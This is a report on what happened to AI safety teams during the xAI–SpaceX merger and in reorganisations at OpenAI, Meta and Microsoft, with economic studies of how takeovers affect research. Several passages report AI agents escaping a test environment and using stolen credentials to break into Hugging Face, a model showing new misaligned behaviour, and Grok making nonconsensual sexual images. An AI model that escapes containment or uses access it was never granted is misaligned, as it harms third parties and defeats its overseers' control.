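Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) pointed to xAI's billions of dollars of debt, its well-funded rivals and its scant revenue, much of which came from Musk's other companies. SpaceX's refinancing in March supports that description. The company borrowed $20 billion and paid off five sets of X and xAI loans and notes, including xAI notes with 12.5 per cent interest. The new loan costs a benchmark rate plus at most 1.75 percentage points, the kind of terms banks offer a strong borrower. SpaceX could also draw on the $4.4 billion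 profit that Starlink, its satellite internet business, made in 2025.

Musk gave a different reason for the deal. Berg (2026) reported in *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger* that Musk wanted to put AI data centres in orbit because he thought Earth would not have enough electricity for them. xAI could also still raise money. In 2025 the AI business took in $16 billion more from loans and similar financing than in 2024.

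xAI could still borrow money, and its merger into SpaceX was not a distressed sale. But xAI was paying 12.5 per cent on some of its debt and needed more money every quarter. Musk rescued it before it had to look for a buyer.

The finances improved quickly. From April to June 2026, the AI business had revenue of $2.56 billion, up 247 per cent on a year earlier, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). It still lost $1.26 billion, according to Barchart's *SpaceX stock falls 12% after company’s first earnings report*. Fortune's *SpaceX revenue surges 92% to $7.8 billion* (2026) credited new cloud-computing contracts for the improvement. In May, Anthropic, a safety-focused competitor, agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use about 325,000 chips in xAI's data centres, with lower fees in the first two months.

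### Safety at xAI before the deal

According to *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026), xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba led both the company's research and its safety work.

In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety framework that applied only to models it had not yet begun to develop (xAI, 2025). The company promised an update within three months but took six. The August version covered malicious use and loss of control, and described thresholds and measurements that xAI "may utilize". On 31 December xAI issued another version, which sorted the behaviours it would test for into three groups: how easily people could abuse a model, whether the model had worrying tendencies such as deceiving its users, and whether it had skills, such as hacking, that people could use to cause harm.

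By then Grok was at the centre of a scandal. Late in 2025, users flooded X with sexualised images that Grok had made of real people without their consent, allegedly including children. *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?* put the number of sexualised images at more than a million. California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop, and officials in several countries called for action against Grok or a temporary ban. After some delay, xAI said it had changed the chatbot to block such images. xAI had also had to correct Grok in the summer of 2025, when the chatbot praised Hitler.

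Former xAI engineer Devin Kim claims that managers had been ignoring warnings for months. In a lawsuit reported in Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), he says that he complained repeatedly that xAI was neglecting safety, and that the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leaders. These are one side's allegations, but the date he gives for his firing is more than four months before the SpaceX deal.

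### The founders leave

Ba announced his departure on 10 February, eight days after the deal. Tony Wu, the co-founder who led work on reasoning, had announced his the day before, and at least 11 engineers also announced that week that they were leaving. Ba thanked Musk and made no public complaint. Musk told staff that he was reorganising the company "to improve speed of execution" and had needed to part with some people, but did not say which departures were voluntary.

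In March, xAI also lost Guodong Zhang, the co-founder who oversaw image generation, the product behind the scandal. Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). By 7 May, the chief financial officer and every co-founder except Musk had left, and Michael Nicolls, a senior vice-president of SpaceX, was running xAI, according to The Information. In August, Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026) referred to "the division previously known as xAI".

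Four co-founders had left before the deal, the first in 2024. The rest left within about three months of it, so the deal and the reorganisation that followed probably sped up departures that had already begun. Curry suggested another motive for leaving, that founders might want to cash in their valuable stock options. SpaceX was planning to list its shares, which would make them much easier to sell.

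### "Everyone's job is safety"

Within days of Ba's departure, a former employee told The Verge that safety was "a dead org at xAI". Another told the outlet there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", in either the image model or the chatbot, according to Futurism's *Safety Last*. The second source said Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he regarded safety measures as censorship. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reported that many staff were disillusioned with the lack of safety standards and the focus on sexual content.

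Musk replied that safety was everyone's job, according to MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026). This is partly reasonable, since the engineers who build an image generator are well placed to stop it from undressing people, but in this case the engineers had released a product that needed correcting after a worldwide outcry.

The two former employees were anonymous and may have had grievances, but their accounts fit the scandal and Kim's lawsuit. The accounts are weaker evidence about the merger, because at least one of the two left before the February departures and was mostly describing xAI when it was still independent.

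xAI's written policy outlasted the man who had led its safety work. On 30 June 2026 xAI (2026) published a new version of the framework, which kept the three groups of behaviours from December and used terms from the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. SpaceX had evidently not abandoned the framework, but publishing one doesn't show that anyone has the staff or authority to apply it.

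Outside reviewers gave xAI a failing grade for safety in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of AI developers by a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, though part of that fall may reflect improvement at Meta, which rose from sixth to fourth. The grade came out five months after the deal and about seven months after the image scandal began, so it is hard to tell how much either contributed. Better evidence would be the number of people working on safety before and after Ba left, and whether xAI tested each new model and published the results before releasing it.

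### What SpaceX told investors

xAI came under new disclosure rules when it joined a company that was about to list its shares. SpaceX had to tell investors what could go wrong with Grok, and it warned that the "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode carried "heightened risks", including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". It also disclosed investigations in the United States and abroad into allegations that people had used its AI products to create explicit images of adults without their consent and sexualised images of children. Ireland's data protection regulator had opened a large inquiry in February 2026, the month of the deal.

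SpaceX also warned of deception by AI systems and the use of its models in cyberattacks. It said it devoted significant resources to developing, testing and maintaining its AI technologies but might not find every fault before it caused trouble. These warnings treated safety failures mainly as a source of lawsuits, fines and lost customers. SpaceX also warned that new AI laws could raise its costs, delay new systems or force it to restrict features, "including less constrained modes". Risk sections are meant to list threats to the business, so this one is little evidence of how SpaceX makes decisions. But it does show that the company saw a commercial interest in keeping the modes that regulators were most likely to object to.

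By then, SpaceX had set aside more than $500 million for possible legal losses, partly because of complaints about Grok's images (Zeff and Dave, 2026, *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*). For comparison, the whole AI business had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter. A cost of that size could persuade even an owner who doesn't care about safety research to pay for better filters.

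SpaceX told investors about the risks of Spicy mode but not that the head of safety had left. SOC Investment Group, which advises union-linked pension funds and owns no SpaceX shares, complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that SpaceX had not mentioned the co-founders' exits or Musk's promise to rebuild xAI. Bloomberg noted that SpaceX had referred in general terms to "changes in personnel".

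Shareholders have little power to change how SpaceX is run. Musk's special shares let him choose most of its directors, and stock exchange rules don't require a company controlled by one person to have a majority of independent directors. SpaceX's bylaws also require arbitration for certain shareholder claims, which keeps them out of open court.

### What the deal changed

| Development | Before the deal | After the deal |
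|---|---|---|
| Debt and funding | Heavy losses and some very expensive debt | SpaceX refinanced the debt and paid for faster expansion |
| Founders | Four had left | All the others except Musk left |
| Management | xAI's own executives, under Musk | A SpaceX executive, under Musk |
| Image scandal | Began in late 2025 | Lawsuits and investigations continued |
| Complaints about safety | An engineer says he raised them before September 2025 | Former staff took them to the press |
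| Safety framework | Three versions, the last in December 2025 | Another version in June 2026 |

The merger directly caused the new funding and, most likely, the change in management. It did not cause the scandal, and the complaints about safety began before the merger. Its role in Ba's departure is the hardest to determine, because Ba left during a reorganisation that Musk linked to the merger, but Ba has not publicly said why he left.

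The deal also meant that SpaceX could rent out xAI's computers. SpaceX said it had enough capacity for its own models as well as for Anthropic, but xAI's safety experiments now use chips that could earn rent instead. SpaceX also told investors that it might move spending from AI to its other businesses if it needed fewer data centres, so the rescue does not guarantee xAI's budget.

xAI is a poor stand-in for a lab like Anthropic. It described its aim as understanding the universe, not making AI safe, and it had the same controlling owner throughout. A safety-focused lab would have more to lose in a takeover, and a new owner might treat it better or worse than Musk treated xAI.

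The case tests whether a struggling lab's safety work improves once it has money. The first few months were discouraging. SpaceX paid off xAI's expensive debts and spent billions on its data centres, but reviewers still gave its safety work a failing grade. Five months is a short time to rebuild a safety team. But if former employees are right that Musk sees safety as censorship, lack of money was never the main obstacle, just as debt alone did not explain his cuts at Twitter.

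## How do safety teams fare in cuts and reorganisations when no company is sold?

The head of safety at xAI left within days of its sale to SpaceX, but safety staff also leave companies that have not been sold. Since 2022, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have all closed or broken up teams that looked for harms in their own products, and none of the three had changed owners. These cases give a rough idea of what safety teams lose without a takeover. If such teams often disappear within two or three years at independent companies, the disappearance of one after a takeover is weak evidence that the buyer is to blame.

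The comparison probably makes safety teams look more fragile than they are, because reporters write about it when a company closes an ethics team but rarely when it adds two people to one.

### The layoffs of 2022 and 2023

The technology industry's last real slump began in 2022. In July Meta reported its first fall in revenue since going public a decade earlier, and by September its shares had lost more than half their value that year. Meta then closed its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen engineers and ethics specialists who had looked for possible harms in new products since 2018. Meta said it would move most of them to other roles but did not guarantee everyone a job, according to *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022). Meta also said it was still committed to the team's aims.

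The closure can't have saved much. Even at $500,000 per person, the team would have cost about $12 million a year, roughly a thousandth of the $10 billion Meta was spending on virtual worlds.

Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 members at its peak in 2020, including designers and philosophers. They helped product staff apply the company's AI principles, which came from a separate Office of Responsible AI. In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven and transferred most of the others within the company. On 6 March 2023 it eliminated the remaining jobs as part of 10,000 layoffs.

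Managers justified the first and larger cut by the need for speed. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* quotes a recording in which John Montgomery, a vice-president, told the team that Microsoft's leaders wanted OpenAI's newest models in customers' hands "at a very high speed". An employee asked him to reconsider, and he declined. Microsoft had told investors that each 1 per cent of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. The slump may explain why the last seven people lost their jobs, but most of the team had already gone because Microsoft was rushing to release AI products ahead of its competitors.

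Neither team seems to have had the power to hold back a product. In 2022 the Microsoft team examined Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. When given an artist's name and a medium such as painting, the tool produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. The team proposed blocking the names of living artists and setting up a marketplace where artists could sell their work. Employees said Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in a few countries that October. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch to address the team's concerns. In both accounts, product managers chose which advice to take, and they could still do so after the team had gone.

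### Meta's cuts in a boom

By October 2025 Meta had money again and planned to invest $72 billion that year, but it still cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some at FAIR, its long-standing research laboratory. AP's *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025) reported that the company spared TBD Lab, the newer unit that works on its large language models, and kept hiring for it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", according to Fortune (2025).

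FAIR's position resembled that of alignment researchers, although it was not a safety team and did not approve releases. Its work was long-term, and it competed with product teams for computing power, according to R&D World. Meta encouraged the people it had cut to apply for other jobs in the company.

Safety reviews also involve conversations that slow decisions. At about the same time, Meta told its risk division that it would eliminate several of the division's roles, according to Particle.news' *Meta Cuts 600 Jobs in Superintelligence Lab to Speed Decisions*.

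### OpenAI's promised fifth

OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff more often than either company, and did so while investors were competing to fund it. In July 2023 it created the superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to work on controlling highly capable AI, and publicly promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, citing a person familiar with the team, that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the promised 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each year, 5 per cent in each year, or very little until the fourth year. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total had doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been 5 per cent of the total by 2025.

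About six people told Kahn that the team never came close to 20 per cent, however that figure was interpreted. It had an ordinary budget that managers reviewed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. A New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but it lacked the chips for its more ambitious experiments.

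Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the board crisis of November 2023. Sutskever never returned to work after Altman was reinstated, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the start. Both accounts may be right, and either way the team's computing power depended on a senior person's influence rather than on the public promise.

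Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team, ten months into a four-year commitment, and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Goldman (2024) reported that their work would become part of the company's broader research. At least six safety researchers from other teams had also left in the months before.

OpenAI's exit agreements gave people who left a strong reason to keep quiet, because the company could take back their shares if they criticised it. After the news site Vox revealed the terms, Altman said he had not known about them, that OpenAI had never used them, and that it would change them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned, told Fortune (2024) that staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI also faced a "chilling effect". He said the communications and lobbying departments had gained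 influence over what was fit to publish.

The superalignment team did research and had no known role in approving launches. Executives made those decisions, and the board could overrule them. Later in May 2024, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations to the board. Altman led it (Morris, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, 2024), and most of its members were company insiders (IT Brew, *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives*, 2024). That September, OpenAI announced that the committee would become a body of independent directors, without Altman, and would have the power to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The formal authority to stop a launch therefore became stronger four months after OpenAI closed its best-known safety team.

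### AGI readiness and mission alignment

In October 2024 OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left and said one reason was the limits on what he could publish.

OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026). The team's six members had worked to turn safety principles into daily practice. In March 2026, Sam Altman gave up direct oversight of safety.

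Neither team is known to have had a say over individual launches, so closing them did not change who could approve a release. But OpenAI lost people whose job was to ask whether the whole company was living up to its stated purpose, a question that does not naturally fall to any product group.

### The merger of safety and research

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. She reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems since 2024, told staff he was leaving. Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis, reporting to Glaese. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

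Chen's explanation, in a memo seen by the Wired reporter Maxwell Zeff, was that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He told Wired that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

That week OpenAI had released GPT-5.6, which the company said showed worrying kinds of misaligned behaviour that earlier models had not. Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for nine years, also announced his departure. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that by mid-August the head of ethics was leaving too. Senior commercial executives also left in the same period, as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public.

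Nothing published indicates that Heidecke could stop a launch on his own, or that Jain can. A safety manager who wants to delay a launch now has to persuade Glaese, who is also responsible for research, and then Chen, whose main job is to produce better models. The independent directors' committee could presumably still step in, but only if someone told it about the problem.

### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

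In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them.

OpenAI denied this. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, who all reported to Jain. The newspaper did not withdraw its report.

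Both sides accept that OpenAI has divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They differ over whether people who work in separate groups but share a boss are still a team. Constantin's own criticism was that "no single team now holds the whole picture". OpenAI could answer that Jain does, but she also runs the rest of safety systems and may have little time to combine the findings herself. In July, Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that OpenAI still had a head of preparedness, hired earlier in the year. OpenAI's statement to Constantin did not mention that post.

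The change looked worse because it followed OpenAI's disclosure in July that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI described the reorganisation as streamlining before its share listing.

Here too, the formal power to delay a release seems to have stayed with executives and the directors' committee. But they depend on others to tell them how dangerous a model is. Before July, one team could give them a single assessment, but now they must rely on several assessments or on Jain's summary of them.

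### Three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. They published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies on 8 October, and OpenAI replied the next day that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported.

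Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

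OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It gave no details of what the three had shared, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), so outsiders can't judge who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and safety researchers know some of the most dangerous secrets. But the three wrote that the way OpenAI had talked about their dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly, which could be true even if they broke a rule.

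In an earlier dispute of this kind, Leopold Aschenbrenner sent OpenAI's board a memo on the company's weak protection against spies before OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said that the company officially warned him for sending the memo and, before dismissing him, questioned him about the superalignment team's loyalty.

None of the three researchers is known to have had any power over launches. Their influence came from what they knew and whom they could tell, including METR, which published a detailed report on the break-in in late August.

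### Who could delay a release

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Meta closes Responsible Innovation (2022) | Executives | No known change |
| Microsoft closes ethics and society (2022–23) | Product executives, advised by the team | Product executives, advised by specialists in their own groups |
| Meta cuts FAIR (2025) | Executives | No known change |
| OpenAI closes superalignment (May 2024) | Executives and the board | The same, and from September 2024 a committee of independent directors |
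| OpenAI closes AGI Readiness (2024) and Mission Alignment (2026) | Executives and the directors' committee | No known change |
| OpenAI merges safety and research (July 2026) | Executives and the committee | The same, but safety managers' objections go through the head of research |
| OpenAI divides preparedness work (July 2026) | Executives and the committee, advised by one team | The same, advised by several subject leaders under the head of safety |
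| OpenAI dismisses three researchers (2026) | Executives and the committee | No known change |

No published account describes any of the closed teams as having a veto over releases. They could test, advise and complain, and their employers could take those abilities away without changing any release rules.

A buyer that breaks up a lab's safety team may therefore be doing what the lab would have done anyway. Google's transfer of its responsibility staff in 2026, twelve years after it bought DeepMind, looks much like OpenAI's reorganisation a month earlier. But after taking over Twitter, Musk dismissed its whole ethics team within about a week, while Microsoft took five months to close its team and found other jobs for most of the members. That difference may be due as much to Twitter's debt as to the sale. A lab that ran out of money without finding a buyer might dismiss its safety staff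 just as abruptly.

### Separate or embedded?

The companies defend these changes by arguing that safety specialists have more influence inside the teams that build things. Montgomery told Microsoft's ethics staff that their work was "evolving" and that more of it would happen in product groups. Microsoft later said it had increased the number of people in those groups who were accountable for its AI principles (Meyer, 2023, *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*). After Leike resigned, Altman and Brockman similarly argued for "a very tight feedback loop" between safety and the development of models.

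This argument is reasonable because a specialist who works with the developers can see a problem while they are still training the model and can change the data or the training method. A separate team may first see the model a few weeks before launch, when any serious fix means a delay that everyone has a reason to resist. A late review can do even less when releases are closer together. The Bing memo also shows that a separate team can achieve little if product managers are free to ignore it.

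Critics reply that embedded specialists answer to people whose success depends on releasing products. The newsletter writer aidatumpoint argued in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* that the chain of command at OpenAI mattered more than how many safety leaders had left. Members of a separate team, like a bank's risk managers, have a boss whose job is to raise objections, and they can back each other up.

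Critics also worry that nobody will see the whole risk. The Hugging Face break-in involved both hacking, which a cybersecurity group would study, and agents acting outside their instructions, which alignment researchers would study. Each group could have judged its own part of the risk tolerable without noticing that the combined risk was not. But according to the Financial Times, OpenAI still had a separate preparedness team when the break-in happened. That team did not prevent the break-in, so the incident is poor evidence for either side.

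Embedding safety staff in product groups also makes cuts harder to see. When OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team, reporters could count about 25 people and ask where they had gone. If those people had been spread across ten product groups, OpenAI could have moved them to other work one at a time, and outsiders would probably not have found out. This matters most in a financial crisis, when managers are looking for people to reassign.

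Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI while it moved other staff into product groups. A lab could similarly embed the specialists who fix models in its product teams and keep a separate group to judge whether the fixes worked. That would cost more, and the separate group would still need early access to models and someone willing to act on its findings.

### What would settle the dispute

Both sides make predictions that could be checked against company records. If Chen is right, OpenAI's safety staff should have received models earlier in development since July 2026, and developers should have made more changes at their request. If the critics are right, OpenAI should be missing more dangers that span several subjects, and staff who object should be being overruled more often or giving up.

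The number of delayed launches would not be enough to decide between them, because fewer delays could mean that specialists had fixed problems early or that they had stopped asking for delays. To tell these apart, an outsider would need a dated record of each concern, who heard it, and what the developers then changed. It would also help to know how many of the people Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI reassigned were still working mainly on safety a year later.

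Even with such records, comparing OpenAI before and after it reorganised could mislead, because its models also became more capable and its releases more frequent during that time. A fairer test would compare several companies with similar models and different structures. METR or another outside evaluator could do this if companies gave it the records and their staff felt safe talking to it. OpenAI's staff may be less willing to talk to an evaluator after the October dismissals.

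## What do mergers and downturns do to long-term research in other industries?

Economists have made comparisons of this kind in other industries, using patent records that cover thousands of takeovers. Each patent lists its inventors, its owner and the earlier patents it builds on, so researchers can follow a scientist through a takeover and count the patents she files afterwards. They can also count how often other patents cite each one, which is a rough measure of its importance.

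Most of these studies are about drug research, which, much like safety research, is slow and expensive and depends on a few highly skilled people. But a successful drug can earn its owner a fortune, while a successful alignment method may earn nothing directly.

### Did the merger cause the decline?

When a company's research declines after a takeover, the decline may have started earlier and may be why the company was for sale. Ornaghi's working paper on the drug industry, *Mergers and Innovation*, cites evidence that large firms merge when their patents are about to expire and they have little in development to replace them.

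Takeovers can also look better than they are because buyers choose the strongest companies. Spanish manufacturers under foreign control outperform those that remain Spanish-owned, but up to two-thirds of that gap exists because multinationals picked firms that were already more productive, according to VoxEU's *Innovation and foreign ownership*.

The usual remedy is to compare changes instead of levels:

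effect of takeover = (change at acquired firms) − (change at comparable firms without a takeover)

The calculation is easy, but finding comparable firms is hard. Two of the best-known studies found ways to do it. One used mergers that fell through because of bad luck, and the other compared drug projects that competed with the buyer's own with projects that didn't.

### Research inside conglomerates

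In *Firm Boundaries Matter*, Seru (2014) compared companies that completed a friendly merger with companies whose friendly merger failed. He read news reports on the failed deals and kept only deals that failed for reasons unrelated to the target's research, such as the stock market crash of 1987. Both groups had attracted a willing buyer, so chance should mostly explain which mergers were completed.

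He measured novelty by the average number of citations a firm's patents received. After a completed merger, novelty fell by about 60 per cent relative to the firms whose deals had collapsed. Only diversifying mergers, in which the target joined a conglomerate with other lines of business, had this effect. The fall was larger when the conglomerate already regularly moved money between its divisions.

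Many inventors left after these mergers, but they left at a similar rate when a merger fell through, so a failed takeover may unsettle people too. Most of the damage came from inventors who stayed, because the impact of their work fell by more than half.

Seru's explanation is that researchers know far more about a new project than the executives at headquarters do. If headquarters can move money between divisions, researchers have a reason to oversell their work. Executives know this, so they become reluctant to back novel projects. The firm can end up with mediocre research even though nobody set out to harm it.

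This explanation applies well to safety research. Executives at a cloud company would struggle to judge whether an alignment project is promising, and they can reassign chips much more easily than a chemistry laboratory. OpenAI's superalignment team had this problem without any takeover, since managers reviewed its budget every quarter. The 60 per cent figure doesn't apply to safety research, because it measures citations to patents. A lab's sale to another AI developer would also be more like the mergers in which Seru found no fall.

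The published abstract of *Firm Boundaries Matter* also reports that conglomerates with more novel research tend to give divisions control of their own research budgets. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a lab negotiating a sale should ask for a research budget that headquarters can't divert.

Koh, Wang and You (2020) also used withdrawn mergers as a comparison and likewise found that acquired firms became less innovative. But the conglomerates in their study got more innovation from their research spending than single-business firms did, particularly when their divisions worked on related technologies. A buyer could therefore be satisfied with its research as a whole while the acquired lab's work declined.

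### Drug projects that buyers drop

In 2013 the drug company Questcor bought the American rights to Synacthen, a potential competitor to its own drug Acthar, which treats infantile spasms and other rare conditions. Questcor never developed Synacthen, and the Federal Trade Commission argued that the company had bought the rights to protect Acthar's monopoly.

Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, looked for this behaviour in the records of more than 16,000 drug projects. They called a project overlapping if the buyer already had a drug, in development or on sale, that treated the same kind of disease by the same mechanism. Overlapping projects were 23.4 per cent less likely to stay in active development than projects acquired by firms with no competing drug. The two groups had shown no detectable difference before the sales. If takeovers harmed research only by disrupting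 it, there should be no such gap. The gap was concentrated where the buyer had few competitors and where its own patent had years left to run.

The researchers also tested more innocent explanations. The result held when the acquired company had only one drug, which suggests that buyers weren't just keeping the best of several projects and dropping the others. Nor did buyers seem to want the scientists more than the drug, since only 22 per cent of the acquired firms' inventors ended up working for them, and those who did became no more productive.

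Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3 to 7.4 per cent of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions, so the great majority of buyers had other motives. They also leave open whether such deals harm society overall, because the prospect of selling to a large firm encourages people to start drug companies.

Few firms would buy a lab just to suppress its safety research, because most of that research, such as work on alignment methods, doesn't take customers away from a chatbot. The danger is greater for research that threatens the buyer's existing income, such as a test that makes its best-selling model look unsafe.

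### Mergers between large drug firms

Overlap between merging companies disrupts research even when nobody intends it. Ornaghi studied 27 mergers between large drug companies from 1988 to 2004. On average, the merged firms' patenting fell by more than 25 per cent and their research spending by about 6 per cent, according to *Non-price Effects of Mergers and Acquisitions*, a review for the European Commission (Haucap and Stiebale, 2023). Patents fell much more than spending, which suggests that reduced funding was not the main cause, although Ornaghi's estimates of patents per dollar were imprecise.

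Ornaghi found that the more similar merging drug firms' technologies were, the worse the firms did afterwards. He suggests that much of a drug firm's knowledge is in its scientists' heads, and that overlap gives managers a reason to dismiss some of them. When Glaxo bought Wellcome in the mid-1990s, it closed Wellcome's main British research site, which had about 1,500 scientists and other staff. Experts thought Glaxo lost more talent than it had expected. A developer that already had an alignment team might likewise see a purchased lab's team as a duplicate.

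Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale (2019), in *How mergers affect innovation*, compared merging drug firms in Europe with similar firms unaffected by mergers. Within four years of a merger, patenting had fallen by more than 40 per cent at the merged firms and by 25 per cent at their competitors. The competitors may have patented less because firms in research-heavy industries innovate partly to take business from each other, and a merger weakens that pressure. If AI developers do some of their safety work to keep up with one another, a merger could reduce it even at companies outside the deal. Nobody has measured how much safety work they do for that reason.

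### What happens to the scientists

Other economists have followed individual inventors. *The impact of acquisitions on the productivity of inventors at semiconductor firms* (Kapoor and Lim, 2007) covers American chip companies. *The Impact of Acquisitions in the Biotechnology Sector on R&D Productivity* (Verginer, Parisi and colleagues, 2022) follows 15,318 biotech inventors. *Do Pharmaceutical Acquisitions Undermine Innovation by Disrupting Human Capital* (Ornaghi and Cassi, 2026) is the newest and broadest of these studies.

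| Study | Purchases | Comparison group | Result for acquired inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and Lim | 54 chip companies, 1991–98 | Inventors at similar firms without a takeover | Less productive for five years |
| Verginer and colleagues | 1,375 biotech purchases, 1990–2010 | Inventors at firms that buyers acquired later | Retention down 13.5%; patents, weighted by citations, down 35% |
| Ornaghi and Cassi | More than 500 drug-industry purchases, 1988–2015 | Inventors at firms without a takeover | 7 to 17 percentage points more likely to stop patenting; output down about 11% for those who stayed and 30% for those who moved |

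Kapoor and Lim also compared the acquired inventors with the buyer's own. The acquired inventors were less productive for two years and then caught up, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Buying companies for new competencies*, but they remained less productive than inventors at independent firms. It seems that the disruption was temporary but the effects of working for a large company lasted. Large firms find it hard to match the rewards and control over their own work that people have at small firms. The loss of productivity was smaller when the acquired firm was large relative to its buyer and the two had similar routines, so a three-person alignment start-up would probably suffer more than a lab with thousands of staff.

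The studies conflict on who loses most. Ornaghi and Cassi found a sharper fall among people who moved to another employer, while Verginer and colleagues found a sharper fall among those who stayed, especially if their expertise was closely tied to the acquired company. Their different measures and comparison groups may explain the conflict. Together, the studies provide no clear guidance for a safety researcher deciding whether to leave after a takeover.

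Ornaghi and Cassi found that the most productive drug inventors are normally less likely than others to stop patenting, but that most of this difference disappeared after a takeover. Their results give little support to a November 2022 tweet by Elon Musk, quoted at the start of Verginer and colleagues' paper, in which he said he was not too worried because the best people were staying. He was presumably talking about Twitter.

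Ornaghi and Cassi call these deals "manslaughter acquisitions" because the buyer does the damage without meaning to. They can't tell why any individual stopped patenting, and some may have retired or become managers. They found that inventors who worked with the buyer's scientists had only small and temporary losses, though these inventors had already been more productive beforehand. *Acquisition integration and productivity losses in the technical core* offers a related hypothesis, that integration is hardest on scientists who lose the most status and centrality. A lab's head of safety would be an obvious example.

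People who leave may take their ideas with them. In *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship*, Kim (2020) used US Census records on purchases of high-tech start-ups between 1990 and 2011, and found that the acquired staff became much more likely to found companies. He suggests that buyers give the staff's ideas a low priority, so the staff pursue them elsewhere. Safety researchers might do this too, but they would lose access to the lab's strongest models, and in a crash they would be looking for money when it is hard to raise.

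### When acquired firms innovate more

Takeovers do not always harm innovation. Guadalupe, Kuzmina and Thomas (2012), in *Innovation and Foreign Ownership*, followed about 2,800 Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2006. Foreign companies bought 165 of them. The buyers preferred strong firms, so the researchers gave more weight to the independent firms that most resembled the acquired ones. After the takeovers, the acquired firms introduced more new production methods, typically new machinery along with a new way of organising work, and their sales rose by 18 per cent.

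The evidence for an increase in new products was weaker. Once the researchers had allowed for other differences, the increase was statistically significant only among firms that began exporting through their new parent. This fits their explanation that a foreign parent opens up a larger market, which makes it easier to recover the fixed cost of an improvement.

The same logic favours misuse filters much more than alignment research, because filters cost a lot to design but little to apply to another million users.

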